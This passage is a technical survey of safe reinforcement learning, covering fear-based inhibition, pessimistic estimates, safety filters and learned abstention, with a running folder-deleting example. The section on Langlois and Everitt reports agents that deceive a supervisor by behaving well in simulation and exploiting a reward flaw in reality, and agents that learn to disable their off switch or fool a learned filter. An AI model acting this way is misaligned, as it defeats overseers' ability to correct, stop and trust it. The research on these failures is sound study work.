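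The folder agent illustrates the reviewer's point, since raising its penalty from 20 to 33 is enough to stop it from deleting. The designer has to find the right penalty, but a program can help. *ROSARL* (2023) keeps a single reward and has the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. In one test, the agent received its current estimate of the necessary penalty as its reward whenever it walked into lava.

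The reviewer also objected that a weighted bias is not strictly safe. At ω = 0.5, the agent prefers to withdraw only if V_p is larger than the difference between the Q-values of continuing and withdrawing. If the promised reward is large enough, the agent continues even if doing so kills it. The reviewer suggested using a fixed threshold instead, beyond which the agent would not consider an action at all.

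Mahajan and colleagues replied that the separate memory does protect the agent "up to a point", because success doesn't overwrite the fear. They added that with ω at 0.9 or 1, fear still leads to withdrawal when rewards are high. They are right about the memory, but the objection was about which action the agent chooses, and at any ω below 1 reward can still outweigh the remaining fear. In their simulations, an agent with ω fixed at 0.9 was neither safe nor efficient. *eLife*'s editors judged the evidence for the flexible agent convincing, but that evidence concerns total pain, not whether the agent avoids a single fatal step.

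### Learning what not to do

The earlier MaxPain algorithm, from Elfwing and Seymour's *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017), uses a separate learner for punishment instead of a built-in reaction. It learns "what to do" and "what not to do" independently, then combines them. The reward learner assumes the agent will take the best action in future, as Q-learning does, while the punishment learner assumes it will take the worst.

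Suppose an agent at the edge of a hole can step in, for a punishment of −1, or step away. If we count only punishments and assume the best action, the edge has a value of 0, the same as anywhere else, because the agent can always step away. If we assume the worst action, the edge is worth −1. With γ = 0.9, a square one step from the edge is then worth −0.9, and a square two steps away is worth −0.81. Because these nearby squares also have negative values, the agent keeps some distance from the hole.

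The punishment half in effect learns how to get hurt as much as possible, and the agent favors the opposite actions. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) examined this reversal and found that assuming the worst action worked better with this reversal than assuming the best. Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid and in a delayed version of the mountain car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They reported much safer behavior early in learning. Mahajan and Seymour describe later work with a small wheeled robot, in which learning to avoid pain early helped the robot reach its goals later.

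In these designs the two halves learn separately and meet only when the agent chooses an action. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, let each half influence what the other learns. The reward-seeking policy starts from the probabilities that the pain-avoiding policy assigns and adjusts them by its own values:

P(action) is proportional to P_avoid(action) × exp(η·Q⁺(action))

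where Q⁺ counts only rewards and η sets how much they matter. Suppose the pain-avoiding policy gives a risky shortcut a 10% chance and a detour 90%. If η·Q⁺ is 1 higher for the shortcut, the agent takes it 23% of the time. If it is 5 higher, the agent takes it 94% of the time. As in Mahajan and colleagues' agent, a large enough reward outweighs the caution.

Wang and Uchibe addressed two problems in training. Early on, both policies relied on poor value estimates and could become overconfident. The agent then learned too little about punishment and took shortcuts toward the goal, so Wang and Uchibe mixed some random choice into both policies. Later, because the agent avoided pain, it often collected too few painful experiences to learn from, much like the simulated learner that stopped its gloomy thoughts early. Wang and Uchibe kept a separate store of experiences that reflected the pain-seeking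 policy, so that the punishment half still had enough of them to train on.

Wang and Uchibe tested the coupled agent on a simulated robot in three mazes, with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for a collision. An ordinary learner with a single reward had the longest paths and the most collisions. The coupled agent's paths were about as good as those of its predecessor, which learned the two halves separately. Its collision rate was more stable, but it learned a little more slowly at first. Wang and Uchibe chose the coupled agent's settings in this study but took the other methods' settings from earlier work, which may have given their agent an advantage. They also say that agents of this kind learn from failures instead of preventing them.

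### Instincts, fear of catastrophe and filters

Animals don't have to learn every danger for themselves. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, imitated this with two neural networks. One is a policy network that learns by trial and error during the agent's life. The other is an instinct network that changes only from one generation to the next, through random mutation and selection of the best agents. The instinct network produces an action of its own and a suppression signal between 0 and 1:

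final action = signal × policy's action + (1 − signal) × instinct's action

A signal of 1 leaves the policy in control, and a signal of 0 replaces it. The networks receive the agent's position and its distance from hazards, so these inputs trigger the suppression.

Each agent had to find one of four goals it could not see, in a flat area with four hazardous zones. Each step inside a zone carried a penalty of 10. Grbic and Risi scored how well the agents approached the goals after one policy update (closer to zero is better) and measured how often they entered a zone.

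| Agent | Goal score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary learning from scratch | −13.3 | 75.9 |
| Evolved policy and instinct, instinct switched off | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Evolved instinct, random policy | −13.7 | 33.4 |

In the first two rows, agents that evolved without an instinct were just as safe as those that evolved with one, but they did not reach the goals consistently and scored much worse on average. The instinct therefore improved performance without reducing violations. When Grbic and Risi switched it off in agents that had evolved with it, violations rose from almost none to 8.6, so the policy had come to depend on it. An instinct also can't adapt to new dangers, and Grbic and Risi assumed that the hazards were the same in every task.

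In 2016, Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed intrinsic fear, which is triggered by a predicted catastrophe. As Grbic and Risi describe it, a second module learns from labeled examples to predict the probability that a catastrophe is near, and the Q-learner's objective includes this prediction. The fear thus changes the values the agent learns instead of biasing its choices afterward. It also recombines reward and danger into one sum, so a large reward can outweigh the danger.

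*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) uses a memory module, modeled on how people acquire fears from others, to produce a similar signal. Its agent learned from only a few examples to avoid states that ended an episode without an informative penalty. Setting the threshold for fear too low had an effect that the paper likens to generalized anxiety disorder.

A filter comes closer to the fixed threshold that the *eLife* reviewer wanted. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy to maximize reward and a second, the backup policy, only to stay safe. From the backup policy the agent learns a safety cost for each state, which is higher the more danger lies ahead. Before the agent acts, the filter looks for the action closest to the reward-maximizing one that satisfies

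(1/β)·log E[exp(β·C)] ≤ ξ

Here C is the safety cost of the next state, E is the average over the possible next states, ξ is the limit, and β sets how much the worst possibilities count. Suppose C is 1 with probability 97% and 5 with probability 3%. The plain average is 1.12. The left side of the condition is about 1.15 at β = 0.1 and 1.96 at β = 1, so a limit of 1.5 allows the action at the lower β and blocks it at the higher one.

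The possible next states include those predicted by different plausible models of the world, so this filter can respond to uncertainty as well as to past punishment. Under certain assumptions, it also puts an upper bound on the chance of leaving the safe region at each step.

Lederer and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated running robot with an uncertain body mass. The robot was rewarded for speed but had a speed limit, so safety conflicted directly with reward. Raising β or lowering ξ reduced both the number of violations and the reward. Violations still occurred, partly because the experiment enforced the limit only softly. If β is too high, no action satisfies the condition and the agent becomes "too phobic to act", much like Mahajan and colleagues' agent when ω was fixed at 0.9.

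The case for these designs relies little on serotonin, so an engineer could use any of them without first establishing what serotonin does. Mahajan and colleagues cite one study of serotonin in human decisions and another of the dorsal raphe nucleus in fear, but they base their model on Pavlovian fear and link it mainly to the amygdala. Elfwing and Seymour cite evidence that the brain has a separate system for punishment, and Wang and Uchibe cite separate but interacting pathways for reward and punishment. Grbic and Risi cite infants' innate fear of snakes and spiders. Lederer and colleagues cite response inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual response, and its link to people's attitudes to risk.

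### The folder agent with a flexible weight

Suppose the folder agent gets a fear system whose withdrawal action is to leave the folder alone. After the agent has deleted many folders, 97% of which were duplicates, its Q is 0.37 for deleting and 0 for leaving. Its V_p is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. Deleting has a strength of 0.37(1 − ω) and leaving has 0.6ω, so the agent favors leaving the folder when ω is above about 0.38.

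The agent keeps being surprised, because a duplicate brings 0.63 more than it expected and a mistake brings 20.37 less. The average size of the error therefore stays near 1.22. With κ at 6.5, as in the grid, ω would stay at 1 and the agent would never prefer to delete anything. With κ at 0.2, ω is about 0.24 and the agent favors deleting, while with κ at 0.4, ω is about 0.49 and it favors leaving the folder. The designer's choice of κ therefore determines what the agent does, and more experience at the same rate of mistakes would not change the result.

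The caution at κ = 0.4 is also short-lived. Leaving a folder alone brings no punishment and no surprise, so V_p falls by 10% and Ω by 6% each time. After two or three folders, deleting is the stronger action again, although the agent has learned nothing new about whether such folders are duplicates. Stopping left the learner's estimates unchanged in Dayan and Huys's simulation, but here it reduces the agent's fear. The design would suit this agent better if withdrawing meant opening the folder and comparing the files, because that would produce evidence about whether they are duplicates.

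An agent with few past cases is in more danger. If the true chance of a duplicate is 0.85, about one such agent in five will make its first ten deletions without a mistake. It has never been punished, so its V_p is 0 and no value of ω can make it more cautious. Each success has also surprised it less, and the flexible weight depends on past surprises, not on how little the agent knows. A filter like Lederer and colleagues' could stop this agent before its first mistake if the filter's set of models includes one in which 15% of the folders are not duplicates.

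## Conservative action: pessimistic estimates, baselines and safety filters

Engineers can also account directly for an agent's uncertainty by making it conservative, so that it still acts, but on cautious estimates or within limits. The agent may do nothing in a particular case, either because doing nothing looks best on those estimates or because the limits allow nothing else.

### Choosing by a low estimate

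Pessimism means choosing by a low but plausible estimate of an action's value instead of the average estimate. A common way to get the low estimate is to subtract a margin:

lower bound = average estimate − k × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in an estimate based on that many cases, and k sets how cautious the agent is. The low end of the folder agent's plausible range for the chance of a duplicate was 0.85. A pessimistic agent uses that figure, which makes deleting worth −2.15, so it leaves the folder alone. With the average estimate of 0.97, it would have deleted the folder.

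The agent becomes less cautious as it gathers evidence. If k is 2 and 97% of its past cases were duplicates, it needs about 375 cases before its lower bound passes the break-even probability of 0.952. With ten thousand cases, the lower bound is 0.967, and deleting has an expected value of 0.30 even at that bound.

However, a pessimistic agent that leaves every folder alone never collects the 375 cases unless it can check folders without deleting them or a mentor supplies the experience. Without either, it is as stuck as Dayan and Huys's simulated learner. Agents that learn by trial and error therefore often use an upper bound instead, which leads them to try whatever might turn out well. Pessimism is better suited to offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed log of past behavior and can't try anything.

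Ordinary Q-learning does badly on a fixed log because it values each state by the action with the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5. An agent that could act would try that action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't, so the error remains and spreads to the values of earlier states.

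Conservative Q-Learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, adds a penalty to the usual training error:

penalty = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, logged action)

The sum covers every action available in the state. If the logged action has a value of 0.3 and an untried action has a value of 1, the penalty is about 1.10. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the untried action's value and raising the logged action's value. The method treats an action's absence from the log as a reason to doubt its value, without measuring uncertainty.

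Other methods subtract an explicit margin for uncertainty at each step of the value calculation. In 2021, Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved that how far such an agent falls short of the best policy depends on how well the log covers that policy's actions. The log doesn't have to cover bad actions, because the margin keeps the agent away from them.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models. One way to improve a model's answers is to generate many and keep the one a scoring program rates highest. With enough answers, the top-rated one is likely to be overrated. In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a pessimistic selection rule and proved that, unlike with the usual method, its results don't get worse as the number of answers grows.

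Pessimistic estimates can fail when the logged data come from situations unlike the one the agent faces. For example, an agent might apply the narrow range of estimates it learned from ten thousand temporary folders to a folder of family photographs.

Pessimism can also fail to inhibit the agent when the agent knows little about the consequences of doing nothing. Suppose a full disk might crash a server, so that leaving the folder alone could be worth anything from −5 to 0. The agent's pessimistic estimate is now −5 for leaving the folder alone and −2.15 for deleting it, so it deletes the folder. Pessimism inhibits the agent only if the agent can be fairly sure that its fallback action is safe.

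### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer often has a baseline, a policy that already works reasonably well. In the folder example, this might be a script that deletes only exact copies and earns an average reward of 0.2 per folder. An agent can use the baseline as its standard and depart from it only within limits.

In 2016, Yifan Wu and colleagues proposed conservative bandits, a method for an agent that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. The agent may experiment as long as

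total expected reward after t choices ≥ (1 − a) × t × baseline's average reward

where a is the share of the baseline's earnings that it may give up. Before it tries something uncertain, it assumes the lower bound for that option. If the total could then fall below the limit, it follows the baseline instead.

Suppose a is 0.1 and the agent has followed the script for 117 folders, earning 23.4. It now considers deleting a folder that the script would leave alone. At the lower bound of −2.15, its total would drop to 21.25, just above the 21.24 required after 118 folders, so it may delete the folder. It could not have done so one folder earlier.

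Unlike a purely pessimistic agent, this agent keeps experimenting and so keeps learning. But the limit protects only its total reward, so after enough safe choices the agent may risk a folder that holds somebody's only copy of their photographs.

Safe policy improvement applies a similar test to a fixed log. In a 2015 method from Philip Thomas and colleagues, a new policy replaces the baseline only if a lower bound on its performance is high enough. Otherwise the program reports that it found no solution. A 2019 method from Romain Laroche and colleagues works on individual actions in each state. If the log contains too few examples of an action in some state, the agent copies the baseline's probability of taking it, and it improves on the baseline only where it has enough data. A folder agent that had seen only four folders of photographs would treat the fifth as the baseline script does.

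With this approach, an agent is more cautious when a situation is unfamiliar, but how safe that makes it depends on the baseline it follows. If the baseline script treats links as folders, an agent that copies it in unfamiliar cases will make the same mistake.

### Limits on average cost

A designer can also keep harm out of the reward and limit it separately. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes reward subject to a limit d on expected cost:

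maximize E[Σ γᵗ·r] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·c] ≤ d

Here r is the reward at step t, c is the cost, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Many algorithms solve this by maximizing r − λ·c, raising λ while the expected cost is over the limit and lowering it otherwise. λ works like the penalty for a wrong deletion, except that the algorithm sets its size automatically.

Suppose the limit is one wrong deletion per hundred folders. An agent that is wrong 3% of the time, and can't tell which 3%, can meet the limit by deleting a random third of the folders, but it still wrongly deletes an average of one folder in every hundred. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to limiting average cost because this allows rare catastrophes, and some applications can't accept even one.

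### Checking each action before it happens

Safety filters, also called shields, check an agent's actions and differ in how they handle the unsafe ones. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide filters with strict guarantees into three types:

- Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a fallback action or for a randomly chosen safe one.
- Projection executes the safe action closest to the one proposed.
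- Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses.

With masking, the remaining probabilities are scaled up:

P_masked(a) = P(a) / (total probability of the safe actions)

If a policy assigns a 60% probability to deleting a folder, 30% to moving it to the trash and 10% to leaving it in place, and deletion fails the safety check, the probabilities of the other two actions rise to 75% and 25%.

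Projection needs a measure of distance between actions. That is natural for speeds but not for deleting folders. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a control barrier function h, which is positive wherever the robot is safe. It can simply be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −k·h

With k at 0.5 per second, a robot 2 meters from a wall may approach it at up to 1 meter per second, and a robot 1 meter away may approach at up to 0.5 meters per second. If the policy proposes 3 meters per second at a distance of 2 meters, the robot drives at 1 meter per second.

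A filter's guarantee depends on several assumptions. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything the real system might do, including noise and anything the designers don't know about it. The system must start in a safe state, and its sensors must be accurate within known limits. Every safe state must also offer at least one action that keeps the system safe. The check may reject a safe action but must never pass an unsafe one. If it rejects too many safe actions, a self-driving car might stay at the side of the road forever. A filter that treated links as ordinary folders, as the coding agent did, would have approved deleting the live files.

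Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter, which changes every unsafe action and no safe one, does not reduce performance in the long run, although engineers have often assumed that filters do. An agent that trains behind such a filter, and keeps it afterward, can earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

One study tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action to check that the car could still reach a safe stop, and it allowed no violations during training. The other used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than two methods without filters. Rewards with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

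### Comparison with Pavlovian inhibition

| Method | What triggers restraint | Does it fade with evidence? | How it goes wrong | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlovian inhibition | Predicted punishment | Only if the agent meets the situation again without harm | Withdrawal is itself harmful, or the danger has passed | A built-in reaction with a learned trigger |
| Pessimism | A low lower bound, or no data | Yes, if data keep coming | The data come from a different situation | The learned values |
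| Baseline | Too little evidence that a change is safe | Yes, as the log grows | The baseline is bad | Partly in a policy supplied from outside |
| Safety filter | A failed check | Only if the check is updated | The model or the sensors are wrong | Outside the task policy |

Pessimism and Pavlovian inhibition can both make an agent hold back, but pessimism responds to uncertainty, while Pavlovian inhibition responds to learned predictions of punishment. If an action has caused a small punishment ten thousand times, a Pavlovian agent has a strong tendency to withdraw. A pessimistic agent still takes the action if it also earns a larger reward, because the outcome is well established. The pessimistic agent does hold back from an unfamiliar action that has never caused harm, whereas the Pavlovian agent has no learned reason to avoid it.

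A filter that applies a rule written by engineers is not learned inhibition. Learned filters are harder to classify, because the combined system has learned to hold back but the policy inside it may not have. Lederer and colleagues and *FAITH* (2026), a paper on filters for complex robots, both describe filters that learn from experience which states are dangerous. In *FAITH*, the task reward has no safety term, and the policy encounters danger only through the filter's corrections.

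### Taking the filter away

Dayan and Huys's model predicts that removing an inhibition will reveal what the learner did not learn while the inhibition protected it. Engineers have run very similar experiments by training agents with a safety filter and then testing them without it.

Yang and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal in a flat world with obstacles, then tested them in 1,000 random layouts, counting any collision as a failure. During training, some agents also received a penalty whenever they proposed an action that the barrier condition ruled out, and the penalty grew with the size of the correction.

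| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no such penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained behind the filter alone was nearly perfect until it lost the filter, and then it did worse than an agent that had never had one. All the agents' rewards included a penalty for collisions, but this agent learned little from it because collisions hardly ever happened behind the filter.

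The last column also shows that the penalty for unsafe proposals accounted for most of the improvement in success without a filter. Training with the filter as well raised that success rate by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training. Yang and colleagues also used the combined method to train a humanoid robot, which climbed stairs 0.3 meters high without a filter.

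The size of the penalty matters too. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to follow a figure eight, with limits on its position, speed and tilt. The highest possible return was 250.

| Weight of the penalty for corrections | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
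| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy that performed best with the filter performed very poorly without it. At a weight of 10, the average return didn't change, but it varied much more between runs. Every policy broke the limits without the filter, so a high return doesn't mean that the drone was safe. Higher penalties reduced the number of violations but didn't eliminate them.

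Adding a filter late also has drawbacks. A drone trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 222.1 on its own and 200.2 when a filter corrected it. It had violated a limit in 83% of its training steps, compared with 0.2% for drones trained with a filter. Lederer and colleagues also add their filter only after the reward-seeking policy is trained.

Losing the filter doesn't always cause a collapse. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on three tasks, with ten random starting points for each setup. These are some of their results for one type of filter:

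| Task | Penalty when the filter intervened | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking a spacecraft in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking a spacecraft in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking a spacecraft in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking a spacecraft in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

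Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on a filter, and that whether an agent does so is partly luck. Yang and colleagues' figures should therefore be read with caution, because they describe variation between test layouts, not between training runs. The pendulum agents probably avoided depending on the filter because the reward for balancing already favored staying upright, far from the limit. In docking, a fast approach brings the spacecraft closer to its goal but breaks the speed limit, so the filter had more to correct.

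These results support the serotonin model's prediction. Dayan and Huys's learner followed a fixed policy, so inhibition could only leave it uninformed, but a policy trained with a filter can also adapt to being corrected. It may learn to steer straight at obstacles because the filter always turns it aside. That would explain how an agent could end up worse than one that never had a filter.

### Why the learning algorithm matters

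Whether an agent adapts to corrections depends on how it learns. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied what happens when the executed action differs from the one the policy chose.

Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there (the "max" in its prediction error), even if a supervisor would block that action. If a supervisor corrects the agent's action and the agent records the action actually executed, the reward and next state are the same as if the agent had chosen that action itself. Q-learning therefore learns the policy that would be best if nobody intervened.

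A related algorithm, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa, replaces the "max" with the value of the next action actually executed. If a supervisor often intervenes in some state, and this reduces the reward, that state gets a lower value. The agent learns to avoid that state but ignores the correction to its current action. Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favor those with the highest total reward. That total reflects every effect of a correction, so these agents take corrections fully into account.

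Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a small world where the agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and could either complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned 1 more in each case. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3.

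| Algorithm | Where it worked | In the simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Would exploit |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works properly | Exploits |

The evolution strategy earned the most by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning's low score, because its failures show the supervisor that the reward has a flaw. In another test, Q-learning left its own off switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it. But Q-learning also failed to avoid interference that harmed it, drinking whisky that made its later moves unreliable when the other two did not.

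The action an agent records matters as much as its algorithm. If a Q-learning agent records the action it proposed instead of the one executed, it learns about the filter as part of its environment. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend recording the proposed action for on-policy algorithms, which learn from the choices of their current policy. They used one such algorithm, proximal policy optimization. Hamilton and colleagues found dependence on the filter more often with that algorithm than with an off-policy one. The difference between on-policy and off-policy learning doesn't fully explain the problem, though, because Langlois and Everitt describe an on-policy algorithm that ignores corrections just as Q-learning does.

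The folder agent can learn the wrong value from either kind of record. Suppose the true chance of a duplicate is 0.85, and a filter compares the files and blocks every wrong deletion. If the agent records what it proposed, proposing to delete earns 1 in 85% of cases and 0 in the rest, so it learns a value of 0.85. If it records what was executed, every recorded deletion is of a duplicate, so it learns a value of 1. Without the filter, deleting is worth −2.15. Either agent would still choose to delete if the filter were removed, and about 15% of its deletions would destroy files that were not duplicates.

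Langlois and Everitt's proof for Q-learning does not rule this out. It assumes that the agent observes everything relevant about its situation, but here only the filter has information about which folders are duplicates. It also assumes that the agent executes every action in every state repeatedly. A working filter prevents the agent from executing blocked actions, so the agent's estimate of a blocked action's value stays at its initial value.

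A penalty for corrections gives the agent the missing information. If the agent records its proposals and receives a penalty of c whenever the filter blocks one, it values deleting at 0.85 − 0.15c. A penalty of 2 leaves that value at 0.55, so the agent still depends on the filter. With a penalty above about 5.7, it learns to leave folders alone, and at 20 it learns the true value of −2.15 without destroying anything. The drone's dependence on the weight of its penalty may have a similar explanation. Hamilton and colleagues describe another remedy, which they had not yet tested, in which the agent also learns from an estimate of what the blocked action would have done.

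A designer can instead keep the filter in place permanently. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robots that compete in a game, describes it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, and its policies learn to avoid needless corrections. Oh and colleagues' proof also assumes the same filter in both. A policy that has not learned what is dangerous can then operate without causing harm, as long as the filter's assumptions hold.

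An agent penalized for corrections can avoid the penalty by proposing safe actions, but also by getting unsafe ones past the check. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

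## Abstention: learning when not to act

A designer can teach an agent when to abstain, rather than make it conservative, by including inaction as an explicit option with its own score.

### Chow's rule

Suppose an agent scores 1 for a success, −λ for a failure and 0 for abstaining. If its chance of success is q, acting has an expected score of

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, only when

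q > λ/(1 + λ)

Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. If the penalty for failure equals the reward for success, the agent should act when its chance of success is above 0.5. At λ = 20, the folder agent's break-even chance is 20/21, or about 0.952, so it deletes when it estimates its chance of success at 0.97.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a more general form of the rule, in which the agent picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and rejects the case if even that loss exceeds the loss from rejecting. The agent only needs to know which side of the threshold its chance of success is on. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a mistake has a loss of 1 and rejecting has a loss of 0.2, so a classifier should answer only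 when it is more than 80% sure, and it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96% sure. But a high penalty for mistakes raises the threshold to a level where small errors in the estimated chance of success matter. To estimate a chance of about 0.95 to within one percentage point, the folder agent would need about 1,900 past cases.

Chow's rule differs from pessimism because it uses only the agent's best estimate, whatever evidence lies behind it.

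| Evidence that the folder is a duplicate | Chow's rule | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 97% of ten thousand similar cases | Delete | Delete |
| 90% of ten thousand similar cases | Leave | Leave |
| An estimate of 97% from a few cases | Delete | Leave |

In the second row, the agent abstains even though it knows the odds very well, because a 10% chance of losing 20 is too high. In the third row, Chow's rule gives the better expected score if 0.97 is the right average over everything the agent considers possible. However, Chow assumed the probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in real problems they usually aren't, and cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off. If the agent estimates 0.97 whenever the true probability is 0.85, it will delete every such folder under Chow's rule and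 lose an average of 2.15 each time.

### Selective prediction

Selective prediction applies the same idea to models that classify images, diagnose patients or answer questions. The model produces an answer and a confidence score, and a selection function releases the answer only if the score meets a threshold (Rabanser, 2025, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*). Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases in which the model answers, and usually makes the remaining answers more accurate.

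The gain in accuracy depends on how well the scores rank the cases. Suppose a model judges 90 of 100 folders correctly and has to choose 90 to act on. It avoids all ten mistakes if they have the ten lowest scores, but about nine remain among the 90 if the scores are unrelated to whether it is right.

Engineers often correct an overconfident model by rescaling its scores, for example by turning every 0.99 into 0.93. This helps an agent that follows Chow's rule, because its threshold is a fixed probability. But Rabanser points out that this kind of rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so at 90% coverage the model would still act on the same 90 of 100 folders. If a folder of photographs and a true duplicate have the same score, rescaling can't separate them.

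*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) divides the gap between a real selective classifier and an ideal one into five parts: bad ranking, noise in the task itself, the limits of the model, chance variation in the sample, and practical problems such as data that differ from the training data. The agent that mistook links for folders had a problem of the last kind.

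Rabanser shows that an operator can also train a model to report artificially low confidence for a chosen group of people, and so deny them service, while its overall accuracy stays high.

### When a single loss can be unlimited

To use Chow's rule, an agent must know its chance of success and the penalty. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that starts out knowing neither and has no mentor to ask. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input described by n numbers. It can abstain, for a reward of 0, or act by following a policy it learned earlier. Acting earns at most 1 on average but can lose any amount.

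The point where all n numbers are zero represents a completely familiar situation, in which acting is worthwhile. The further an input is from that point, the less familiar it is. Liaw and Plaut assume that similar inputs have similar rewards:

difference in reward ≤ L × distance between the inputs

Suppose L is 1 and acting earns 0.5 at the familiar point. Acting then earns at least 0.1 at a distance of 0.4, but could lose as much as 9.5 at a distance of 10. The assumption therefore limits losses near familiar inputs but allows large losses far from them. It fails when two inputs look almost the same but lead to very different outcomes, as an ordinary folder and a link to live files might.

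Liaw and Plaut measure the agent by its regret, the total reward it misses compared with always making the better choice. An agent learns successfully if its average regret per round falls toward zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

Their first proof concerns agents that act in the first round whatever the input is, as standard bandit algorithms do. Suppose acting earns 1 − L × distance. The expected regret of the first round is then at least

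L × (average distance) − 1

and if the average distance is infinite, so is the regret. An average can be infinite even though every single distance is finite. For example, let the distance be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, and there is no end to them. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before acting doesn't help, because the next input is just as likely to be extreme. The proof does depend on such extreme inputs. If the distances follow a bell curve, the first action has a finite expected cost and a reckless agent can recover from it.

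The second proof shows that caution isn't always enough either. Every input now lies at distance T, and the agent is in one of two equally likely worlds. In the good world acting always earns 1, and in the bad world it earns 1 − LT. The inputs look the same in both, so the agent can learn which world it is in only by acting.

- If it ever acts, there is an even chance that the world is bad, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2.
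- If it never acts, there is an even chance that the world is good, so its expected regret is at least T/2.

With L = 1 and T = 1,000, these come to 499.5 and 500, or about half a point per round. A longer horizon doesn't reduce this average. Liaw and Plaut conclude that an agent that meets only very unfamiliar inputs has no safe way to learn and should always abstain.

### The trusted region

Between these extremes, where some inputs are familiar and others aren't, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm learns only near what the agent knows:

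1. Around the familiar point, it marks out a trusted region with a radius of ln T, the natural logarithm of the number of rounds.
2. If an input is outside the region, the agent abstains.
3. The algorithm divides the region into small cubes and keeps the average reward from acting in each one.
4. If an input is inside the region, the agent acts, unless an upper bound on the reward in that cube is below zero. In that case it abstains in the cube from then on.

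The upper bound is the cube's average reward so far, plus one margin for noise and another for variation within the cube. An agent with no experience of a cube can't rule it out, so it acts. A pessimistic agent would use a lower bound instead. This agent is cautious only in that it stays inside the region, where the smoothness assumption limits the size of any single loss. With 500,000 rounds and L = 1, the radius is about 13, so the average reward for acting can't fall much below −13.

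Liaw and Plaut proved that, apart from constants, expected regret grows no faster than

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

The first part covers mistakes inside the region, and the second covers opportunities the agent misses outside it. If the distribution of inputs stays fixed, both grow more slowly than T. But the guarantee concerns the very long run. Even with n = 1 and a million rounds, the first part is about 1.9 million, while an agent that always abstains can have a regret of at most a million. The exponent approaches 1 as the number of features grows, and Liaw and Plaut say the bound is most meaningful when there are few.

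In Liaw and Plaut's simulations, the cautious algorithm did well long before the bound would guarantee it. Each input was a single number, and there were up to 500,000 rounds. Acting always earned 1 in some runs, and 1 minus the distance in others. The distances either followed a bell curve or had frequent extreme values. The cautious algorithm performed well in all four combinations. A standard algorithm that explored freely did well in three, but failed badly when extreme inputs were common and the reward for acting fell with distance. They didn't test any other cautious algorithm because they found none that allowed a fair comparison.

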